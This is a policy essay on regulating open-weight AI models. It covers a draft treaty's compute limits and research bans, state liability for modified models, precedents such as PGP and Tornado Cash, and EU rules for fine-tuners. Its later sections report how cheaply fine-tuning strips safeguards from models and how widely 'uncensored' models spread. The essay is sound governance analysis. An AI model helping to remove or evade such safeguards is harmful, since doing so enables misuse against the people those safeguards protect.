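Nearly all amateur modifiers would fall in the first row. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per weight for each fragment of text. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion weights on ten million fragments would therefore take about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the amount that a state must report. A run of that size could remove a model's safeguards without coming near any limit in the draft.

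If a volunteer project did reach the second row, the Scher draft would require American and Chinese inspectors to be at the training site and approve the run in writing, whichever country the site was in. The companion text would instead have a new international agency review the plans, and the project could go ahead if the agency didn't respond within 30 days.

To enforce the limits, both texts would have governments track the chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips would have to be in a registered and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. By the draft's figures, that many chips would take a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. An unregistered cluster would therefore train a forbidden new model slowly, but it could exceed the 10²³ limit on further training in about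 ten weeks. This makes the rule much weaker against people who start from someone else's weights.

Finding the smaller clusters would also be difficult. Article V gives states 120 days to register everything above the threshold, but an appendix to the same draft allows up to two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s.

Under the draft, chips count as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Hundreds of volunteers who trained a model over the internet could therefore exceed the threshold, even if each had only one chip. They could not practically move their home computers into a registered facility, so the draft would in effect forbid the project. The draft is less clear about which government would have to stop it, because each party is responsible for clusters within its own jurisdiction, and a network spread over thirty countries might have only a small part in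 each.

Both texts also restrict research, because better methods would let people do more with fewer chips. The companion text covers all research into decentralized training and into training methods for consumer hardware. The Scher draft is narrower, covering decentralized methods that would allow people to develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the limits. A technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to monitor. Parties could not fund, host, teach or publish the banned research, so a developer who put a forbidden training method on a public website would break the law even without running it.

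Each country would set its own penalties, which would have to be proportionate and strong enough to deter. Scher thinks they could plausibly include prison, and guesses that work on the most advanced AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Scher calls the guess speculative. It is most believable for organisations with staff and investors, and Scher lists Prime Intellect, the start-up behind INTELLECT-1, alongside OpenAI as one that would generally obey the law. Punishment would be less of a deterrent to determined individuals because they would be hard to catch. According to an analysis Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models with less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size.

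The draft does little to control weights that are already public. Scher and colleagues say that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They accept that governments cannot stop people from using the open ones and aim only to prevent large modifications. No article in the draft specifically forbids publishing the weights of a permitted model.

This makes sense for a treaty meant to stop superintelligence if existing models cannot do much of the work of building it. In August 2025 the authors thought they could not, but warned that if this changed, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Writing in 2026, Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time a treaty takes effect.

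### One model in five countries

Suppose a company in state A publishes a model's weights. Pseudonymous people in B and C remove the model's safeguards and make it better at hacking. A website in D hosts the modified model, and a criminal in E uses it to shut down hospitals there.

No state has attacked the hospitals, because none of these people works for a government or takes orders from one, and no government has adopted what they did. The question is whether any state failed in a duty of its own. The table is based on the assumptions that due diligence applies to AI and that all five states have joined the Scher draft.

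| State | What it owes under due diligence | What it owes under the Scher draft |
|---|---|---|
| A (release) | To E: reasonable oversight of the release, if A knew or should have known of the danger | Nothing because of the release, if the training was lawful |
| B and C (modification) | To E: an investigation, once they know about the modifiers | Nothing, if the fine-tuning was small |
| D (hosting) | To E: action against the file, once D has a credible warning | Nothing for hosting a permitted model |
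| E (misuse) | To other states: prevention of harm that spreads from E | Nothing because of the attack |

State A had the best chance to prevent the attack, because it could have dealt with a known company before the weights were public. But E would have to show what a careful government would have done, and there is no agreed standard for that.

B and C may not have known that the modifiers existed. If E asks for help, B and C must make a reasonable effort to identify them, but they don't have to succeed. E may not know which countries to ask. It would probably start with D, where the website may have records of who uploaded the file. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to give one another legal assistance, and an AI treaty would need a similar rule for cases like this. D can also have the file taken down, though other people may have copies by then.

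E is unlikely to get compensation from A. A would argue that the causal link between its failure and the damage is too weak, because the modifiers, the website and the criminal all made independent decisions. The International Court of Justice could also hear E's claim only if A consented, either in advance or for this case. E remains responsible for prosecuting the criminal. National law determines whether the company or the modifiers must pay the hospitals.

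Under the draft, nobody has necessarily broken a rule, since it regulates the scale of training and the attack needed very little.

The result changes if the modifiers rent chips in D and train the model for a further 2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the limit. B and C are then responsible for stopping the people, and D for stopping the use of the chips. They owe this to every party to the treaty, including those that have suffered no harm. Any party can raise a complaint, and the state concerned has five days to explain itself. The research rules are meant to cover such arrangements. For example, if a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third, each state is meant to be responsible for the part that takes place on its territory.

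It is less clear whether B breaks the treaty if it never noticed the run. Article I says that each party "prohibits and prevents" forbidden development, which sounds like a guarantee. But Article IV requires a party that discovers an illegal run to report and halt it, which suggests that a run can happen without the state breaking its promise. Negotiators would need to choose between a guarantee, which would make governments answer for runs they could not have detected, and a duty of reasonable effort, which would let a careless government plead ignorance.

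### Objections and replies

If C stays out of the treaty, its modifiers can carry on, and others may move there to join them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, answers that members would stop selling AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-members. Only a few companies can make these, mainly in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and the chips that outsiders already had would gradually wear out. Outsiders who rented chips in member states would face the same monitoring as everyone else. Members would also forbid their citizens to assist banned research anywhere, and researchers who left to continue it would risk arrest.

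This answer works well for large training runs, which need thousands of chips, but poorly for someone in C who has a downloaded model and a handful of chips. The team concedes that a pause cannot remove all the risk without global coverage.

As a last resort, the draft permits cyberattacks and military strikes against any "State or other actor" close to building superintelligence, including countries that never joined. It describes such attacks as self-defence. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The parties can promise not to retaliate against one another for such strikes, but they cannot waive the rights of a country that has not signed.

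Some governments would join and then lack the staff or money to enforce the rules. The OPCW's figures suggest this would be common, and several of its members blame limited staff, high turnover and a shortage of technical expertise. The MIRI team proposes that richer members share the costs and provide technical help, and that the United States and China pay for much of the early monitoring. Members would also get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses. Poor enforcement in a state with few chips matters little to a limit on large-scale training, but one neglected server there could defeat a ban on sharing dangerous weights.

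Free speech is a harder problem for the research ban, since publishing a training method is expression. The closest American precedent that Scher and colleagues discuss is the law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the American government used it to try to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law was constitutional. A treaty would not settle the free speech question, because the Supreme Court has held since 1957 that treaties cannot override the Bill of Rights, and American courts have treated some computer code as speech. If a court struck down the research ban, the United States would still be in breach of the treaty. Scher and colleagues reply that the ban would be narrow, with exemptions for uses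 such as medicine and self-driving cars. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the limits last.

The draft would also have governments track individual researchers. Officials could interview them and monitor where they work and, according to the companion text, their "whereabouts". Scher later lists search warrants, sting operations and lie detectors among the possible methods, and warns that without safeguards governments could misuse some of them for political repression. The authors' main reply is that the alternative is worse, because a superintelligence built without any agreement might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This will persuade readers who think superintelligence is likely and near, but anyone who doubts that would have to accept the monitoring as protection against a danger they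 don't expect.

Without the research ban, the monitoring would have to reach further into private life. Scher and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a job that now takes 16 H100s would take less than one after three years, and eventually home computers would be enough. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

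## What happened when states pursued software that nobody controlled

The treaties in the previous section all depend on governments enforcing rules against their own residents. Governments have already tried this with software that anyone could copy or that ran without an operator. Their record is the best available evidence on premise 3, the claim about state control.

A government that pursues software nobody controls may achieve any one of three outcomes without the others, so a single verdict of success or failure would not show which it achieved. It can punish a person who wrote, ran or shared the software. It can reduce ordinary use by making the software risky or awkward enough that most people give it up. Or it can remove the software, so that nobody can get it or run it.

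### Encryption

In the early 1990s, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. The government wanted to keep foreigners using codes that its intelligence agencies could break. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. A friend posted it online, and copies soon reached other countries. Volunteers in New Zealand and the Netherlands, where American export law was hard to enforce, helped produce the next major version.

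The government could investigate Zimmermann, but PGP kept spreading while it did. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or giving a reason. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the instructions a programmer writes, as a printed book, because the export rules did not cover books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

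Companies were much easier to control. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, gave its American customers strong encryption and offered foreigners a version with 40-bit keys. Such a key has only about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days by trying possible values on some 120 computers. So the export rules weakened the encryption that ordinary people abroad used, even though anyone determined could get PGP. As late as 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export keys and that attackers could exploit this.

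Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the licensing rules in court after officials told him he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had written. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in 1999. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that officials could block publication without a firm deadline or proper court review.

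*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before they did. Under the new rules of January 2000, people could publish encryption source code online without a licence if they sent the government a copy or the web address. The government changed the rules partly because of its court defeats, but also because American software companies had complained for years that they were losing customers to foreign competitors who sold stronger encryption.

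### Tornado Cash

Investigators could question PGP's author, and the software ran on its users' own computers. Tornado Cash is closer to the training network without a coordinator, because its core programs run on a blockchain and nobody can switch them off.

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger of payments that thousands of computers maintain together. Anyone can look up what an address has sent and received. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a tool that hides the link between the address that sends money and the address that receives it. A user puts a fixed sum, such as 1 or 100 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), into a pool with other people's deposits of the same size and receives a secret code. Whoever presents the code can later withdraw that sum to a new address. An observer can tell whose money is coming out if the pool holds only one deposit, but has a one in a thousand chance of guessing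 correctly if it holds a thousand from different people.

The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when someone uses them. Their developers, including Roman Storm, Alexey Pertsev and Roman Semenov, uploaded them in 2019 and could at first alter them. According to Judge Willett's 2024 opinion in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the developers permanently gave up that power in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Holders of a token called TORN could still vote on optional features, but neither they nor the developers could change the pools or take them down.

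Thieves made heavy use of the pools. In August 2022 the U.S. Department of the Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which normally names people, companies and countries. *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking team. Prosecutors later put the criminal proceeds at more than $1 billion, so the Treasury's figure probably includes a lot of lawful money.

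The sanctions made it illegal for Americans, or anyone in the United States, to deal with the listed addresses, but they could not make the pools' software block anyone. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, so users had to find another way to reach the contracts, and some large cryptocurrency exchanges began blocking payments connected with the pools.

### How much use fell

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the most careful measurement of what happened next. It uses every deposit to and withdrawal from the active ETH pools between January 2020 and December 2023 to compare weekly activity before and after the announcement, both overall and for each pool size.

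| Weekly average | Before the sanctions | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |

Total transactions fell 72%, and activity stayed low through the end of 2023. The number of new addresses using the pools also fell and did not recover. TORN lost about 60% of its market value within days. For comparison, its price fell 40% in May 2023 when an attacker seized complete control of the voting system.

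Users rushed to withdraw money from the pools when the sanctions began, but deposits then built up again. Every pool except the largest, for deposits of 100 ETH, came to hold more on average than before the sanctions. A pool's size is a rough measure of how well it hides its users, so Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the mixer still worked, though it probably offered less privacy than before because fewer people were using it.

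Some of the fall may have had other causes. Cryptocurrency prices had collapsed earlier in 2022, and the comparison of pool activity has no similar, unsanctioned service as a control. But the drop was sudden, and the researchers found no sign that traders had expected the announcement. They also could not tell which users were American. Foreigners were mostly free to keep using the service, so use would not have fallen to zero even if every American had obeyed.

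The figures also don't show who left. Law-abiding people had the most to fear from breaking sanctions, whereas the Lazarus Group was already under sanctions and had little more to lose. The analysis firm Elliptic reported in March 2024 that the group had returned to Tornado Cash after police shut down Sinbad, a rival mixer with a central operator. Still, driving away honest users harms criminals somewhat, because a mixer hides each user among the others.

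A later study, *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025), found that use stayed low for longer. It followed Tornado Cash on Ethereum and two other blockchains until June 2025, and activity had not rebounded by then, even though the government had lifted the sanctions. The study attributes this to users' fear for their reputations, which outlasted the legal risk. That may be right, but the data end only three months after the sanctions ended.

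### The companies inside the network

The New York study also looked at whether Ethereum would keep processing the payments. On Ethereum, specialised firms called builders choose waiting transactions and bundle them into blocks. A randomly chosen participant, the proposer, then selects a block to add to the ledger. Twelve builders produced about 79% of the blocks in the sample. If every builder and proposer had refused Tornado Cash transactions, nobody could have used the pools, even though they would still have existed.

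The share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the sanctions. In August 2023, a federal judge in Texas upheld the sanctions, and some large builders stopped including those transactions. Two builders then accounted for more than half of the blocks that still included them. Brownworth and colleagues call this a surprising fragility in a system designed to resist censorship.

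Money does not seem to explain why the others carried on, because blocks with Tornado Cash transactions tended to pay lower fees. The researchers attribute the refusal to cooperate to principle. Doubt about what the law required was probably also a factor, since some builders changed course once a court had ruled. A government that wants to restrain a decentralised network may therefore gain more from a clear rule for a few businesses than from a threat against everyone, but it would still struggle to shut the network down this way. Earlier research cited in the study found that when only some participants refused to process Tornado Cash transactions, the delay was only seconds, so a small willing minority was enough to keep the transactions moving.

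### What the courts allowed

Six Tornado Cash users challenged the sanctions in court with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*, a Reuters story published by Fidelity. One had used the mixer to donate to Ukraine's war effort so that Russian hackers couldn't trace the gift. The users lost in August 2023, in the ruling that changed some builders' minds, and appealed to the Fifth Circuit.

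In November 2024 the appeals court ruled for them. The sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person or country has an interest. Writing for the court, Willett reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that nobody can own a program that nobody can change, delete or stop others from using. The court therefore held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. Willett also noted that the sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from getting their money out.

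The ruling covered only the contracts that nobody could alter, and Willett noted that developers could still disconnect the others. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation that the government could sanction. It also suggested that Congress might update the statute, which dates from 1977. An AI treaty could prompt that kind of new law, so the Treasury's defeat does not show that states lack the legal power to act against ownerless software.

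The sanctions stayed in force for nearly four more months. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) told the trial court that the department had taken Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March and that the case was moot. The judge disagreed, and in April declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

### The developers

Governments had more success against the people who built Tornado Cash. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed. At trial he had argued that the developers could not control what users did with the pools. The judges answered that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, he should have built the software to allow it.

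American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023 and arrested Storm, who lived in Washington State. Two years later, a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries a maximum of five years in prison. The jury deadlocked on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions, according to the law firm Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025). Because of the deadlock, prosecutors could seek a second trial on those charges.

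Prosecutors presented Storm as a man running a business. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted* (2025), said that he and his partners paid for essential infrastructure, promoted the service and took more than $12 million in profit, and that he knew criminals were using it. Someone who uploads a modified AI model for free and never touches it again would be harder to prosecute that way. The Dutch reasoning is more threatening to such a person because the court treated choosing to give up control as a reason for blame, and anyone who publishes a model's weights makes that choice too.

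Neither conviction affected the pools, which need no developer to keep running.

### Ooki DAO

Tornado Cash's developers gave up control of their program entirely, but the founders of the trading service bZx handed control to its users. bZx let customers bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In the United States, a business offering this has to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and check who its customers are. In August 2021 the founders transferred the service to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a network governed by holders of its tokens, which was later renamed Ooki DAO. They had told the community that this would make the service safe from enforcement.

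In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the founders and their company for $250,000 and sued Ooki DAO. A court case cannot start until the defendant has received the papers, and Ooki DAO had no office, director or postal address. The CFTC submitted the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in the DAO's forum. Several cryptocurrency groups objected that a DAO is a technology and so cannot be sued. Judge William Orrick held that under California law the voting token holders were an unincorporated association, a group of people acting together for a common purpose. Members had seen the papers and were discussing them in the forum. The CFTC also served the two founders, who still held tokens.

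Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO, so in June 2023 the judge gave the CFTC a default judgment. The judgment imposed a $643,542 penalty, permanently banned the group from trading and ordered its website shut down.

The judgment's effect on Ooki's users is hard to determine. Thieves had taken about $55 million from the service in November 2021, which could have caused any later fall in use, and closing a website does not delete contracts from a blockchain. Only the founders and their company agreed to pay, and the CFTC could identify them without a new legal theory.

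The case had more effect on other groups. In 2024 another federal judge in California let an investor sue Lido DAO as a partnership, whose members can be personally liable for its debts. Wyoming created a form of non-profit association that protects DAO members from that liability. Fear of lawsuits can therefore push a leaderless group to adopt this form and become a legal entity that can be held responsible.

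The CFTC counted token holders as members of Ooki DAO only if they had voted. Summer Mersinger, one of its commissioners, objected that this would punish people for helping to run the group and encourage them to stay away. A token holder who wanted the DAO to obey the law would have had to vote for that, and voting would have made them liable for its offences.

### Files for printed guns

The rules on printed guns depend on where a person lives. In May 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed published files for a pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Users downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take them down, citing the same export law under which Zimmermann had been investigated. The group complied, but other sites already had copies.

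The Australian state of New South Wales has since made possessing such files a crime, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. New Jersey bans giving them to unlicensed residents. American federal rules require a licence to post ready-to-print gun files on the open internet, because foreigners could download them. But people in most states, including Texas, may keep the files and print from them.

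Strict laws in one country also have little effect elsewhere. The designer of the FGC-9, a 3D-printed carbine whose plans were published in 2020, lived in Germany, where making one is a serious crime. He died in 2021, shortly after a police raid. The design continued to circulate, and rebels in Myanmar have fought with guns made from it.

### The result an agreement needs

| Case | Did a state punish anyone? | Did ordinary use fall? | Did the software disappear? |
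|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | No | Not visibly, though export rules kept strong encryption out of many commercial products | No |
| Tornado Cash | Yes, two developers | Yes, by about 72% | No |
| Ooki DAO | Yes, the founders, and the group on paper | Unclear | No, though the court ordered the website closed |
| Gun files | In places that ban them | Unclear | No |

All four cases support premise 3 if it means that states cannot remove published software, but Tornado Cash is strong evidence against it if it means that states cannot influence how many people use the software. A 72% fall in use might be enough for an agreement that can withstand some violations, but not for one where a single violation would be a catastrophe. The remaining users would probably include the people most likely to ignore the law.

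Punishing developers could still help such an agreement by deterring other developers. These cases provide little evidence of how strong that effect is, because nobody can count the programs that people decided not to write.

### Where AI models differ

Encryption programs were tiny. PGP fitted on a floppy disk, and its source code filled a book of about 900 pages. The weights of Kimi K3 would fill at least 500 million pages at 3,000 characters a page, and downloading them over a home connection of 100 megabits a second takes about a day and a half. People can still copy a file that large, but fewer sites can afford to serve it to thousands of visitors, so a government has fewer places to watch. Many useful models are far smaller, and PGP is a good comparison for those.

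Hardware makes a bigger difference. Any personal computer could run PGP, and Ethereum's participants run Tornado Cash on their users' behalf, but someone has to supply the chips to run a downloaded model. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding all of Kimi K3's weights takes about twenty of them, more than the sixteen that the Scher draft would allow in an unregistered cluster. Users need fewer if they compress the weights or accept a much slower model. Those who want full speed must buy or rent expensive equipment from a business that a state can regulate.

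Encryption and mixing software also stay useful for a long time. The Tornado Cash pools do the same job today as in 2020, whereas Moonshot replaced Kimi K3 as its flagship after about three months. If a government cannot recall an old model but can influence what companies release next, the copies in circulation fall further behind newer ones each year. This helps in enforcing a limit on the most advanced systems more than a ban on a particular use, because a model that can break into a hospital's computers can still do so next year unless the hospital improves its defences.

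People evading controls on AI models have an advantage that Tornado Cash's users lacked, because a modified model works equally well however few people use it. A mixer hides each user's transactions among those of other users, so when sanctions drove some away, Tornado Cash became less effective for those who stayed.

Courts might also give a model's weights less legal protection than source code. The *Bernstein* panel protected source code because programmers read it, and it expressly did not rule on compiled code, which only machines use. Nobody can read ideas in a model's weights the way programmers read them in source code. Governments have hardly tested the point, since American agencies have put few export controls on AI software. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean 2025) argues that many such controls would be ineffective.

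## Who answers for a modified model

A company that releases a model's weights can sign an agreement, but the people who later fine-tune the model have nobody to sign for them. This would matter much less if the company's promise also covered every modified version. A few dozen companies could then, in effect, sign for the thousands of people who modify their models, and premise 2 would be much weaker.

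Suppose a releaser promises that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. Governments could extend that promise to modifiers by giving them legal duties of their own, which would also count against premise 3. The releaser could write the promise into the licence that modifiers accept with the file, or build safeguards into the model that survive further training.

### The one-third rule in European law

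The European Union's AI Act makes the "provider" of a general-purpose model responsible for it. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under their own name. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

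The Act does not specify when someone who changes a model becomes the provider of the new version. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the modifier as the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The Commission expects a change that large to make a significant difference to the model's abilities or risks. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), this test applies only to outsiders, and further training by the original provider never creates a new model. Moonshot's work to turn Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro would therefore count as further development of the same model.

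The estimate of six FLOP per weight for each token, or fragment of text, shows how far ordinary fine-tuning is from that line. For a model with 70 billion weights, it gives:

| | Tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third line | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| A typical fine-tuning run | 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The fine-tuning run is 50,000 times too small to make the modifier a provider under the European test. The number of weights is the same in every row and cancels out, so the test depends only on how much text each party used for training. To become a provider, the modifier would have to train the model on another five trillion tokens. The fine-tuning run is also more than 2,000 times below the Scher draft's limit on further training.

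Modifiers who don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it use a fixed threshold. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10²³ FLOP, about a sixtieth of the threshold in the table. The run in the example would still use only about 1/800 of that amount.

The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the test today and calls the test "primarily forward-looking". The test makes some sense for duties about documentation and copyright, because someone who trains a model on trillions of tokens has a lot to document. But it measures how much training someone did, regardless of its purpose, and a modifier can remove a safeguard with very little training.

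When a modification falls below the threshold, the original releaser remains the only provider. The Commission gives safety duties to those who make large changes to systemic-risk models because, it argues, the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such changes would affect the risk. By the same reasoning, a releaser can foresee small changes, including the removal of safeguards, and should allow for them when it assesses the model. But only providers of systemic-risk models must make that assessment. The model in the example took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵. Unless the Commission designates it as a systemic risk anyway, nobody has a duty under these rules to assess what its fine-tuned copies could do.

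Open-source providers have fewer duties still. A provider can skip the technical documentation and the information for other companies if its model poses no systemic risk, is free of charge, and has public weights and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The provider still needs the copyright policy and the data summary. An open-source provider outside the EU also doesn't have to appoint a representative inside it. This last exemption may matter most for an agreement, because a representative would give regulators someone to hold to account.

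Even a modifier who crossed the threshold might fall outside the Act. It covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", including free ones, so a hobbyist with no business could argue that it doesn't apply. When a consortium has a model built, the guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider, though the consortium itself could be the provider instead. That would cover a project like INTELLECT-1, but it would be harder to identify a provider in a network with no coordinator.

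The one-third rule seems to have stayed in place through 2026. The EU amended the AI Act that summer through the Digital Omnibus, but the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions no change for modifiers. It gives two different 2026 dates for the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, so the Commission may have reissued them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model recalled from the market. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

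One of the Omnibus's new rules shows how a law could cover small modifications. It bans AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans putting systems on the market without reasonable safety measures against such use, and Mayer Brown reports that providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban depends on what a system does, so an hour of fine-tuning could be enough to break the law. However, the ban applies to AI systems, and a file of weights alone may not count as a system until someone builds it into an app.

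A rule like this still has to be enforced against people who run models on their own machines. The EU's requirement to mark AI-generated content took effect on the same day. Tse and colleagues point out that a company that runs a model for its customers can mark everything the model produces, but someone with a downloaded copy can leave the marks out. Even marks that a developer trains into the weights may not survive fine-tuning.

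### Promises written into a licence

A releaser can also set its own rules. Responsible AI licences (RAIL) let people use, change and share a model but forbid certain uses. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, released its language model BLOOM under one in July 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion came out under a similar licence the following month. The forbidden uses include exploiting children, spreading falsehoods to harm others and giving medical advice. Anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, must impose the same restrictions on the next user, so on paper the releaser's terms apply to every later version.

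*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that people who modify a model tend to release their version under a more permissive licence, often in breach of the original terms. Many developers place no restrictions on use when they release a model. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence and Alibaba published Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, two standard software licences that allow any use.

If a modifier breaks the licence terms, normally only the releaser can sue. A hospital that criminals attacked with a modified model is not a party to the licence, and neither is a government that relied on the releaser's promise. The releaser has little reason to sue. It gave the model away, so it would struggle to show that it lost money, and suing users would discourage others from adopting its models.

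The legal grounds for enforcing a model's licence are uncertain too. One is copyright. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source software licence can be liable for copyright infringement. But American copyright law requires a human author, and an automatic process sets a model's weights, so there may be no copyright in them to infringe. The other is contract, which binds only people who accepted the terms, and someone who got the file from a third party may never have seen them.

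The releaser would also have to prove that the offending model was derived from the one it released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that could help. Developers can hide an identifying signal in the weights, and researchers can sometimes reconstruct a model's family tree by comparing its weights with those of other models. These methods can identify the parent model but not the person who modified it.

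Courts have barely tested any of this for AI models. Even a clear win for Meta in a California court would have done little to stop the Chinese military researchers who allegedly used its models.

An agreement could make licences more useful by requiring companies to adopt them and to let someone else, such as a regulator or a foundation, enforce the terms. Many legal systems allow a contract to give rights to an outsider. The European Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions in an open-source licence, so a releaser can add them without losing its exemptions, though a research-only licence would not qualify. A willing enforcer could act even if the releaser did not want to, but it would still have to find the modifier, and most modifiers who remove safeguards on purpose have no reason to give their names.

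### How easily safeguards come off

Safeguards inside the weights would restrain people who modify the model, even if those people had not consented and no one had found them. Such safeguards would therefore count against premise 1 or premise 3, depending on how broadly one reads "control".

Most existing safeguards are too shallow to withstand modification. Developers usually add them late in training, which leaves most of the model's knowledge of dangerous subjects in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who compared this late training to a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

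Researchers have designed many safeguards to be harder to remove, and they often report that their own designs withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues conclude that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps when someone other than the inventor attacks them. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model has processed a batch of text. At the batch size O'Brien and colleagues used, 300 steps is about ten million tokens, a tenth of the fine-tuning run in the European example.

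People often remove safeguards from models, and many publish the result. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The models averaged about 15,000 downloads each, although a few very popular ones raise that figure. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of them as not suitable for all audiences, and flagged files remain available.

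A later count shows how the models spread. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 Hugging Face repositories associated with the removal of safeguards:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original modified models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Models merged from several others | 547 |
| Datasets | 178 |

Two-thirds were compressed copies, usually made so that the model would run on cheaper hardware. One person therefore has to remove a safeguard only once, and others spread the modified model further. The same study found 1,643 applications on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that used or recommended an uncensored model.

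The two counts aren't comparable because the later one includes datasets and used a different search. Both could miss models whose makers don't advertise their changes, and neither could include private copies. Many of these models probably serve fairly harmless purposes, such as adult fiction. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face in February 2026, so fewer than one in 200 was of this kind. Even that small share is a problem if a single dangerous model could defeat the agreement.

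### Leaving the knowledge out

Someone who modifies a model can easily remove its refusals, but adding knowledge the model never had should be harder. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and others on data from which they had first removed text related to biological threats.

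The filter had two stages. A program searched every document for terms from a list of specialised vocabulary and passed any document with at least two of them to a small AI classifier, which assessed whether the content was a concern. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, and filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

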